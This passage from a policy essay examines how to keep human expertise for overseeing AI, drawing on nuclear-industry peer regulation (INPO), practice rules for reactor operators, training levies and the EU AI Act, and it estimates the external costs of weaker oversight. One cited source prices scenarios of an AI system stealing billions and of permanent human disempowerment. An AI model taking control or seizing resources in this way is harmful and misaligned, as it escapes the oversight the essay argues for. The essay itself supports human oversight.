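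*Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the industry after the accident, takes its title from this predicament. In the example of the twenty firms, none could trace the small losses that its rivals' decisions caused, whereas in the nuclear industry the possible loss was enormous and everyone knew where it would come from. Even so, each owner would have preferred the others to pay for safety, so INPO needed a way to press the ones that lagged.

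### Inspection by colleagues

A full peer review brings 18 to 25 experienced people to a plant. They watch staff work, examine maintenance and training, and observe control-room crews handling simulated emergencies. A smaller team visits about two years later, midway between full reviews. INPO rates the plant from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the company's chief executive in person.

The chief executives also meet every year. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, INPO shows them a ranking of plants from best to worst in a closed session. An executive whose plant ranks near the bottom has to face the other executives, whose businesses that plant endangers.

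If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive, then with its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO also sends its evaluations to the plants' collective insurer, and they affect members' premiums. Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance at all, which would make suspension a serious threat. INPO built these powers over time. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more authority.

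INPO has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, an average of $5 million for each of its 22 members, which pay according to how many sites and reactors they run. About a third of its technical staff are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and it expected to borrow some 650 more people for short visits in 2025. These borrowed experts bring current experience and go home knowing how other plants solve the same problems. Because they return, their employers don't lose them the way an AI developer loses its best tester when an audit firm hires her.

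Pooled records also reveal problems that a single plant would miss. Between 1999 and 2003, unplanned shutdowns caused by generator trouble rose from about two a year to about five across the country's roughly one hundred reactors. Even at the higher rate, a typical reactor would have had such a shutdown only once in 20 years, so nobody could have noticed the trend from one plant's records. The industry began specialist reviews in 2004 and suspended them once performance had improved. INPO resumed monitoring in 2016 because new problems had appeared.

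Rees considered the industry's self-regulation a surprising success, and INPO reports that plants now perform at record levels. The median plant produces over 93% of the electricity it could. But owners also had a commercial reason to keep their plants running, and the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979, so INPO can't have caused all of the improvement. INPO also tends to intervene when a problem is at its worst, and some of those problems would have eased anyway. INPO admits that its current goal, to halve the number of serious events from the 2021 level, is proving difficult to meet.

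### The regulator behind it and the cost of secrecy

The NRC can close a plant, which INPO can't do by itself. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant privately for years with little effect. Early in 1988, while the plant was still closed, INPO took its complaints to the company's board, and the two most senior executives soon left. INPO's criticism seems to have had much more effect once the NRC had acted.

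The public also has more at stake in an accident than the owners do. According to a National Academies study, utilities' limited financial exposure keeps them from seeing the risks as the public does. Even if the owners cooperated perfectly, they would therefore tend to choose less safety than their neighbours wanted. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a commission considered a similar institute for offshore oil drilling. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the commission's co-chairman wanted the institute in addition to strong federal regulation.

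In return, the NRC gets to use operating data that INPO collects, and it recognizes the value of INPO's system for accrediting training. If INPO discovers that a plant has broken a federal rule, it makes sure the NRC knows. This saves the NRC work, but the agency also needs experienced staff of its own to judge the information it receives. In May 2026 an NRC commissioner told Congress that the agency was losing its most senior people and replacing them with "interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

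INPO keeps its plant reports confidential and expects members to keep them out of lawsuits. It argues that staff would otherwise be less frank with inspectors, which is plausible. INPO shares the lessons from failures with all its members, so other plants learn more than they did before Three Mile Island. But people who live near a plant don't learn its rating, and independent researchers can't test whether low-rated plants later have more trouble.

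Secrecy also makes INPO's mistakes hard to examine. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid. Neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's inspections had prevented it. After several such leaks, INPO started a new programme of reviews in 2003, but outsiders can't easily find out what its earlier teams had noticed.

### Ostrom's eight principles

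In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom found that fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had kept going for generations tended to share eight features. She presented these as a pattern in the cases she studied and didn't claim that they guarantee success.

The main resource nuclear plants share is the public's willingness to let them operate, and an accident at one plant can exhaust it for all of them. The table compares how that resource is managed with what a profession would need to maintain its shared expertise.

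| Ostrom's principle | Nuclear plants | Shared expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Good fit: every licensed operator belongs to INPO | Poor fit: almost any firm can hire from the profession |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Good fit: dues follow size, and weak plants get more attention | Possible, with different rules for each profession |
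| Users help make the rules | Good fit: owners sit on the board and help write standards | Possible through professional bodies, but future clients have no voice |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Good fit: colleagues from other plants inspect | Poor fit: skill is hard to observe |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Good fit: from a private talk to suspension | Possible where people need a licence, hard elsewhere |
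| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Partial fit: INPO and managers try to agree first | Possible through professional bodies |
| Government allows users to organize | Good fit: INPO has a formal agreement with the NRC | Partial fit: competition law limits agreements about hiring |
| Several layers of organization for large systems | Good fit: plant, company, INPO and a world association | Possible: employer, profession and state |

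Lovett discusses four of the eight principles (boundaries, monitoring, graduated penalties and a say in the rules) and finds them largely absent from the professions most exposed to AI. Licensed professions are better placed. A medical board, for instance, already decides who may practise and can suspend a doctor. Nobody has similar authority over financial analysts or most software engineers.

### How a profession differs from a group of reactors

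A nuclear plant can't move abroad or call itself something else to avoid INPO. A profession has no such boundary, since start-ups and foreign competitors can hire from it too. Firms might agree not to poach each other's trainees, but in the United States such an agreement would probably be illegal. It would also hold down the trainees' pay.

Reactor operators are less mobile than most experts. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, an operator's licence covers one facility and expires when she leaves her employer. A rival can hire her for her general knowledge, but she needs a new licence before she can run its reactor. Her old employer therefore keeps more of the benefit of training her than an engineering office does from training a structural engineer. So INPO's success is weak evidence that firms would cooperate in training people who can leave and immediately be just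 as useful elsewhere.

An inspector can see whether a reactor crew takes the right steps during a simulated loss of cooling. A lawyer's ability to notice a missing clause is harder to test, because an examiner must devise a contract in which the omission looks natural. Professions could develop tests with planted errors, but they would have to keep replacing the tests as people learned what to expect.

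The biggest difference may be how long the harm takes to appear. The owners created INPO within a year of Three Mile Island, an accident nobody could ignore. A shortage of experts would take years to develop, and no single event would reveal it. Executives who cut junior posts today may have retired by then. A profession that waited for a comparable crisis before acting might have too few experienced people left to train their successors.

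### Rules that keep skill in use

Regulators can act sooner by requiring practice than by waiting for errors. To stay active, American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, about a ninth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under a qualified colleague's direction, tour the whole plant and take part in shift handovers before resuming her duties.

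Most shifts are uneventful, so time in the control room doesn't ensure that operators practice anything difficult. They must therefore also pass an operating test every year and a written exam in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years. They rehearse some events, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, every year and others every two years. They may rehearse on a simulator if it reproduces the plant closely enough.

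Airline pilots have a simpler minimum. Gan and Gan report that a pilot may not fly an aircraft for an airline without having made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type in the preceding 90 days. An airline can check this in its records, but it learns little from three landings about whether a pilot can work out what is happening when the automation fails, a skill that seems to fade faster.

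Counting unaided work may not be enough in medicine either. The Polish endoscopists were still doing some examinations without AI when their unaided detection rate fell. If that drop was real, a rule that only required some unaided colonoscopies would not have prevented it. Such a rule would also lower detection for patients, unless the unaided practice itself improved it. If AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points, switching it off for a ninth of examinations lowers the clinic's average by about 0.9 points without such an improvement. Gan and Gan propose starting from the unaided detection rate that the work requires and how long people would have to maintain it before help arrived. A regulator could then test people to set the amount of practice, and require less from those who kept their skill with less.

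The reactor rules may soon change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff in September 2026. The proposal affects the part of the code that contains the shift minimum, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. Newer reactors may need different skills, so flexibility needn't mean less practice, but the NRC would need test results to know whether a smaller minimum was enough.

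### Making every employer pay for training

Practice rules maintain the skills of people who already have them. A government can fund training for beginners by charging every employer a levy and giving the money to the employers that train them.

In the earlier example, an engineering office spends $15,000 to train a beginner and loses $3,000 if she leaves after a year. Suppose ten offices each pay a $1,000 levy into a fund, which gives an office $5,000 for each beginner it trains, up to two beginners a year across all ten offices. An office then gains $2,000 by training a beginner, even if she leaves after a year, while an office that trains nobody still pays the levy. But if the offices that receive the money would have trained their beginners anyway, the levy only moves money between firms.

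England's experience shows how a levy can fail to reach beginners. In April 2017 the British government introduced an apprenticeship levy of 0.5% on wage bills above £3 million. Employers in England could spend their payments on approved apprenticeships.

| Apprenticeships started | 2016/17 | 2017/18 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | about 261,000 | about 161,000 |
| Middle level | about 198,000 | about 166,000 |
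| Higher levels | about 37,000 | about 48,000 |
| Total | about 495,000 | about 376,000 |

The levy was not the only cause of the fall. The government also changed other rules, including what smaller employers had to pay and how much training apprentices had to receive away from their normal work. Some of the lost apprenticeships may have taught very little. But many employers spent the money on existing staff, including managers, because their training also counted as an apprenticeship. A levy for a profession short of beginners would have to pay only for new entrants, and preferably only after they had passed a test of what they could do unaided.

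### Authors who must review

Machine-learning conferences collect contributions in work instead of money. Researchers review each other's papers without pay, so someone who submits many papers and reviews none uses up reviewers' time without replacing it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) introduced reciprocal reviewing for its 2025 meeting, which requires authors to help review.

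According to Gan and Gan, submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of listed reviewers more than doubled, so the number of papers per reviewer fell by more than a fifth. The requirement did not cover area chairs, the more senior people who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Their number grew by only 31.9%, and the load on each rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1. The NeurIPS conference showed a similar pattern.

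These figures don't prove that the requirement brought in the reviewers, since some would have joined anyway as the field grew, and they don't measure the quality of the reviews. An author who reviews only because she must may do it badly or leave it to a language model. The shortage of senior people is harder to solve, because a conference can't turn new authors into experienced area chairs by changing its rules.

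A similar rule could suit open-source projects such as curl, where maintainers have to check the reports people send in. A project could ask anyone filing a third report to first help assess someone else's. But careless reporters would probably write careless assessments, and maintainers would then have to check those too.

### Taxing automation or requiring human review

A tax on automation would discourage firms from replacing reviewers. To set it correctly, officials would need to know how much each replacement costs other people. In the twenty-firm example, the right tax was 1.9 million with the larger spillover and 0.57 million with the smaller one. A flat tax of 1 million would persuade firms to keep their teams in both cases, which would be a mistake when the spillover is smaller.

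Officials would also have to decide what counts as automation. A firm that dismisses eight checkers is easy to identify, but a new firm that never hired any is harder to identify. A tax on the software would also fall on AI tools that find errors people have missed, as they did in curl. The tax would pay for training only if the government spent the revenue on it. A levy on all employers, with grants for those that train beginners, doesn't require a definition of automation, though officials still have to judge the quality of the training.

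The European Union has instead made oversight a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without it.

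Under such a duty, officials have to measure whether overseers catch errors, but they don't have to put a price on the external cost. The duty also increases demand for competent overseers but doesn't itself produce any. At first, firms would mostly compete for the same experts, and might hire some away from regulators. Higher pay could then attract more trainees, if employers still had junior work to train them on.

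Regulators could use the NRC's rules as a model for making Article 26 more specific. They could ask each overseer for a record of recent unaided work and the result of a yearly test with planted errors. A hospital would then have to show that its radiologists can still find a tumour without the software, instead of only giving their names and training dates.

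## How large the external costs are

No published study seems to have directly measured the costs that weaker human oversight of AI imposes on people outside the firm, which officials would need to know to set a tax on automation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents its own model of the harm that AI agents do to outsiders, but notes that nobody has estimated the model's parameters. The book calls for measuring harm per unreviewed action in a real deployment. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or tests people on artificial checking tasks.

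It is still possible to break the cost into parts, find data for some of them and see how much depends on the rest.

### An accounting identity

The external cost per year is the number of errors, times the rise in the chance of missing one, times the loss per missed error, times the share of that loss borne by others. From this one has to subtract the harm from errors that automation prevents. Written out in full, it is

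[E₁(m₁ − m₀) − (E₀ − E₁)m₀] × L × s

where E₀ and E₁ are the errors made each year before and after automation, m₀ and m₁ are the chances that an error gets past every check, L is the loss per missed error and s is the share that falls on others. The prevented errors, E₀ − E₁, count only at the old miss rate, because the old reviewers would have caught the rest.

Suppose a profession makes 10,000 errors a year and its reviewers miss 10% of them, or 1,000. Software cuts the errors to 4,000, but with fewer reviewers 20% are missed, or 800. The software prevents 600 errors that the old reviewers would have missed, while the weaker checking lets through 400 more. If each missed error costs $50,000 and others bear 60% of that, automation saves them $6 million a year. If 40% of errors are missed instead, automation costs them $18 million a year. They break even when 25% are missed.

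The formula also assumes that the remaining errors do as much harm as the old ones did. If they cost $62,500 each instead of $50,000, the $6 million benefit disappears.

| Term | Where there are data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | Fields where the outcome later reveals the error, such as lending | Errors nobody ever finds |
| Rise in the chance of missing one | A few studies, mainly of colonoscopy | Randomized tests of experienced staff at their usual work |
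| Loss per missed error | Insurance claims, court awards, treatment costs | Harm that never leads to a claim |
| Share borne by others | Contracts and liability rules | Records of who finally paid |
| Errors prevented | Trials of AI tools | How serious the prevented errors were |

A small experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) estimated most of these terms for an AI model reviewing written drafts. Trusting a draft too readily saved the reviewer 21 minutes but let through an average of 0.225 additional errors per draft. At 600 minutes of downstream work per error, those errors added an average of 135 minutes per draft. The experiment measured the additional errors, but the 600 minutes was an assumption given in the reviewer's instructions.

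The three estimates below also rest partly on assumptions. They are rough calculations based on figures from published studies, not findings of those studies.

### Missed adenomas and later cancers

If unaided adenoma detection falls by 6.0 percentage points, as it did in the Polish study, doctors find an adenoma in 6,000 fewer patients per 100,000 unaided colonoscopies. Most adenomas never become cancer, so the harm depends on how detection relates to later cancers.

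Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, followed the patients of 136 gastroenterologists in a Californian health system. They found 712 cancers that appeared between six months and ten years after a colonoscopy, or 7.7 per 10,000 patients per year. Patients' risk of such a cancer was 3% lower for each additional percentage point in their doctor's adenoma detection rate.

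At that rate, 100,000 patients would develop about 770 cancers over ten years. A six-point fall in detection multiplies the risk by 1/0.97⁶, or 1.20, which adds about 154 cancers, or one for every 39 patients whose adenomas the doctors missed. Fatal cancers rose faster in the same data, by about 5% per point of lost detection, and a similar calculation gives nearly 60 additional deaths.

Weaknesses in both studies make these figures less reliable. Corley and colleagues compared different doctors, so they didn't observe what happens when one doctor gets worse. They note that doctors who find fewer adenomas may also remove them less completely, which would exaggerate the effect of detection. They also couldn't adjust for how well patients had prepared for the examination. The Polish doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before, which suggests that the number of additional cancers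 could be well below 154.

Later research supports the direction of the link. In *Higher Adenoma Detection Rates at Screening Associated With Lower Long-Term Colorectal Cancer*, Cross, Robbins and colleagues (2022) found it over a median of 17 years in a British trial, though the examination covered only the lower bowel. In *Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program*, hospitals with low detection rates did 22.5% of the colonoscopies but accounted for 45% of the cancers found later. Detection in that programme improved greatly over the years, so the low-detection hospitals' patients had probably been followed for longer, which would explain some of the difference.

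If each cancer in this estimate cost $300,000, an invented figure, and the clinic paid a tenth of that, the external cost would be about $42 million, or $416 per unaided colonoscopy.

The estimate of 154 added cancers per 100,000 unaided colonoscopies doesn't subtract the cancers that AI prevents. A clinic that uses AI in 80% of examinations does 400,000 aided colonoscopies for every 100,000 unaided ones. If AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points, the same arithmetic gives about 673 fewer cancers among the aided patients, far more than the 154 added among the unaided. But many of the additional adenomas that AI finds are tiny. If finding the additional adenomas prevents less than about 23% of the cancers that the Californian data imply, the clinic's patients are worse off overall.

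### A share of the financial crisis

*Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, gives estimates of the output lost to the 2007–2009 financial crisis that range from a few trillion dollars to over $10 trillion. If the loss was $10 trillion, weak screening of borrowers cost $100 billion if it caused 1% of the loss and $1 trillion if it caused 10%.

| Estimate of the total loss | 1% due to weak screening | 10% due to weak screening |
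|---|---|---|
| $5.7 trillion (Congressional Budget Office, output lost by 2018) | $57 billion | $570 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| $13 trillion (if output never fully recovers) | $130 billion | $1.3 trillion |

The totals differ because nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without a crisis. GAO reports that American output fell from $13.3 trillion to $12.7 trillion during the recession, a drop of $0.6 trillion. The much larger estimates assume how output would have grown without the crisis and add up the gap between that and actual output over many years. Starting from $13.3 trillion, an assumed growth rate of 3% a year instead of 2% adds $1.4 trillion to the estimated loss over the first four years.

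The percentages are much less certain than the totals. GAO lists six factors that may have contributed to the crisis, including careless underwriting, faulty rating models and bets on rising house prices, and deliberately doesn't rank them. Even a better study might not produce one correct percentage. Suppose weak screening alone would have cost $1 trillion and falling house prices alone $3 trillion, but together they cost $10 trillion. Good screening would then have saved $7 trillion, and steady prices would have saved $9 trillion. Those savings add up to 160% of the loss because $6 trillion of the damage required both causes and is counted twice.

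Loan sales may explain much of the weak screening, although studies of the 620 credit-score cutoff disagree about this. Even a well-founded estimate of the share due to weak screening would therefore not be the cost of automation.

A loss this rare also has to be averaged over all years, including those without a crisis. GAO lists six American banking crises since the Civil War, about one every 25 years. At that rate, a crisis that costs $100 billion averages $4 billion a year, and one that costs $1 trillion averages $40 billion.

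### Slower growth over thirty years

Lost apprenticeship could cost more than either of these if it slowed growth even slightly. The table assumes an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of America's, and would otherwise grow by 2% annually. The middle row uses the 0.05-percentage-point fall in annual growth that Ide calculates if machines take over 5% of entry-level tasks, and the last row uses his figure for 30%.

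| Fall in annual growth | Output in year 30 | Output lost over 30 years | The same, discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 0.3% lower | $2.1 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 0.05 points | 1.5% lower | $10.3 trillion | $5.6 trillion |
| 0.35 points | 9.8% lower | $70 trillion | $38 trillion |

Only part of these sums would come from uncaught errors, and the size of that part is unknown. The $10.3 trillion is less than 1% of the economy's total output over those thirty years, and a change of 0.05 percentage points in growth would be too small to detect in a real economy.

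Automation also raises productivity. If the one-time gain of 0.71% in Ide's example came immediately, it would add $8.8 trillion over thirty years and leave a net loss of about $1.5 trillion. Discounted at 3% a year, the net loss shrinks to about $0.1 trillion, which is too small to distinguish from zero in an estimate this rough. Whether automation does harm here therefore depends mostly on how much weight one gives to the people who will be working in thirty years, who are also the people who bear the external cost.

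### Why the estimates can't be added together

Estimates of the cost of a crisis and of slower growth both measure lost output. If a shortage of experienced underwriters helped cause the next crisis, adding the two estimates would count some of the same loss twice.

Losses can also be counted twice within a single event. American households lost $9.1 trillion in home equity between 2005 and 2011, according to GAO, and poorer households then spent less, which reduced output. Adding the $9.1 trillion to the lost output would count part of the damage twice. The $9.1 trillion also includes some equity that had existed only because home prices were inflated. Adding compensation to the victims' losses would be double counting too, because a payment such as the Robodebt settlements moves a loss from victims to taxpayers without creating a new one.

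If a shortage of shared expertise raises experts' pay by $10 million, employers lose $10 million and experts gain it. Society loses only if errors go uncaught, work goes undone, or people spend resources competing for the same few experts. A survey of employers' costs from the shortage would still include the $10 million.

### Who counts as "others"

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) lists three failures of automation. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, the property company Zillow lost $500 million by mispricing houses, and the flight-control system MCAS contributed to crashes of Boeing aircraft that killed 346 people. Most of the money lost doesn't count as an external cost, because it was lost mainly by the companies and their shareholders. Nearly all of the deaths do count, because those people had no part in designing the aircraft.

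Other cases are harder to classify. Customers who know that a firm has dropped its reviewers, and pay a lower price because of it, have accepted part of the risk. Patients can rarely make that trade because they don't know how well their doctor performs without AI. Foreign investors who bought American mortgage securities were outsiders too, but an American regulator might give their losses less weight.

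The boundary also depends on which harms one attributes to lost oversight. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts job losses among AI's possible externalities, since firms keep the productivity gains while workers and governments bear the costs of displacement. Those costs may be large, but counting them as costs of lost oversight could make that total look large even if the dismissed reviewers had caught no problems.

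An AI agent's actions can also benefit people who never agreed to them, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a complete account of external costs would subtract those benefits.

### Dividing a shared loss among firms

Banking economists have a method for dividing the cost of a rare disaster among the firms that contribute to it. In *Measuring Systemic Risk*, Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010) start from the observation that a bank's failure harms the economy mainly when banks as a group have too little capital, because otherwise healthy banks can take over its business. When the British bank Barings failed in 1995, for example, the Dutch bank ING bought it and the financial system kept working.

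They define a bank's systemic expected shortfall as

E[z·a − w | W < z·A]

where a is the bank's assets, w is its capital, and A and W are the totals for all banks. A crisis occurs when total capital drops below a fraction z of total assets. The formula gives the average amount by which the bank would fall short of its own required capital in such a crisis. The banks' shortfalls add up to the shortfall of the whole system, so they can serve as shares of the bill.

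Suppose three banks each need $8 billion of capital, and in a crisis they would have $2 billion, $5 billion and $8 billion. Their shortfalls would be $6 billion, $3 billion and nothing. If each missing dollar costs the economy $5, the crisis costs $45 billion. With a 2% chance of a crisis each year, the expected cost is $900 million a year, of which the first bank should pay $600 million and the second $300 million. The paper's full tax also includes a charge for debts that the government guarantees, and adjusts for what it costs banks to raise capital.

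Crises are too rare to supply data on each bank, so Acharya and colleagues use its average share-price loss on the worst 5% of market days, together with how much it has borrowed. In the spring of 2009, regulators tested how much more capital 19 large banks would need if the economy got even worse. The banks' losses on bad days had a correlation of about 0.6 with the capital that regulators told them to raise, as a share of the capital they already had. This correlation is encouraging, but the share prices came from the year before the test, when the crisis was already under way. The paper's ranking of firms as of June 2007, with Bear Stearns first and Lehman Brothers fourth, is not a true forecast, because the researchers chose its weights by fitting them to what happened later.

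### What the method would need for human oversight

Applied to human oversight, the method would measure a firm's ability to catch errors when a shared AI tool fails, instead of a bank's capital. Suppose three hospitals of equal size should each find 80% of planted errors without the tool, but they actually find 50%, 70% and 80%. Their shortfalls are 30, 10 and 0 percentage points. If simultaneous failures would cost patients an average of $4 million a year, dividing that cost in proportion to the shortfalls gives the first hospital a share of $3 million and the second a share of $1 million.

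However, the $4 million is an input to the method, which divides a total among firms but can't determine that total. The method requires both the probability of a shared failure and the harm each point of missing detection would cause.

Banks also have public daily share prices, whereas hospitals usually don't know their own unaided detection rates. The closest equivalent to a bad day in the market might be a short outage of a widely used AI tool. If hospitals recorded what their staff missed during such outages, a regulator could see which hospitals' performance fell most. Tests with planted errors could supply the same information without an outage.

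One bank's spare capital can support the banking system, because a healthy bank can lend where a weak one can't. One hospital's human oversight can support other hospitals in the same way only if its radiologists can read their scans at short notice. Otherwise a hospital that catches 95% of errors doesn't help patients at one that catches 50%, and an average across hospitals would hide the weaker hospital's low rate.

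### Losses too rare to average

Extending the method from bad days to disasters also requires an assumption about how quickly losses grow as they become rarer. Acharya and colleagues assume a power law, in which the shock that sets off a crisis is larger than the one behind a bad day by a factor of

k = (5% ÷ probability of a crisis)^(1/ζ)

If a crisis is a hundred times rarer than a bad day, k is 4.6 when ζ is 3 and 10 when ζ is 2. Researchers can estimate ζ for share prices from long records, but they have no comparable record of failures in human oversight.

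*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) values the loss from an AI system stealing "billions of dollars" at $3 billion, and the loss from permanent human disempowerment at $543.5 trillion, a figure partly based on an earlier attempt to put a price on human extinction. A 1-in-10 annual chance of the theft has an expected cost of $300 million a year. For disempowerment, the expected cost is $54 billion a year if the annual chance is 1 in 10,000, and $0.5 billion if it is one in a million. Nobody has the data to tell those last two probabilities apart, so any total that includes disempowerment depends almost entirely on a guess about its probability. Estimating the cost of dismissing a firm's reviewers also requires knowing how much they would reduce that probability.

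*Cognitive Debt* (Meng 2026), a preliminary theoretical paper, suggests that cost estimates from periods with few AI failures may be too low. In its model, people judge the risk of a failure by how often they have seen one. If they start at 5% and lower their estimate by a tenth after each year without a failure, they put the risk at 1.7% after ten such years. Meanwhile, they rely more on AI and lose skill, so the true risk rises. Expected losses grow faster than reliance because failures become both more likely and more damaging. If the probability of failure and the damage it causes both doubled when reliance doubled, the expected loss would quadruple. An average cost per firm from the early years of adoption would then be far too low for later years. Meng assumes these relationships rather than estimating them, and the proposed tax depends on the ratio of society's unverified work to its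 unaided skill, neither of which anyone measures.

### The unknown that matters most

The table shows how much each estimate changes when one of its inputs moves within a plausible range.

| Unknown | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in unaided detection | 1.6 to 10.5 points | 38 to 290 additional cancers |
| Effect of detection on cancer | 2% to 4% per point | 99 to 214 additional cancers |
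| Total cost of the financial crisis | $5.7 to $13 trillion | Changes the answer about twofold |
| Part due to weak screening | 1% to 10%, but possibly outside this range | Changes it at least tenfold |
| Fall in annual growth | 0.05 to 0.35 points | Changes it about sevenfold |

For ordinary errors, the size of the external cost depends most on how many more errors get through when people check less. In colonoscopy this is the fall in unaided detection, and in lending it makes up much of the guessed 1% or 10%. If reviewers caught almost nothing, dismissing them hardly raises the miss rate, so there is little or no external cost. *READY or Not* (2026) therefore holds that an organization must either measure the success rate of human review or openly state the rate it assumes.

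It is also one of the cheaper unknowns to measure. A group of firms could withdraw human review from randomly chosen work, plant errors in both the reviewed and the unreviewed work, check everything again before release, and count the errors that had got through. They would need about 700 planted errors in each group to reliably distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 15% one, and more checks if they expected almost no errors to get through. *Counting the Bandages* recommends about 3/q audits without a single error before anyone claims that unreviewed work has an error rate below q, or 3,000 audits for a rate of one in a thousand.

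An experiment of this kind would have to run for years to measure lost skill as well as lost attention, and firms would have to retest the same people without their tools. Someone would also have to follow a sample of real missed errors to find out who paid for them. Insurers and public health systems are well placed to do this because they already record claims and treatment costs. With those two kinds of data, a regulator could estimate the external cost of routine errors in one industry fairly well.

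Neither would reveal the probability of a disaster. Gan and Gan point out that a regulator can set a minimum standard for unaided detection without knowing how often the automated checker will fail. But the regulator would still need a rough idea of the loss to decide how much the standard is worth paying for.
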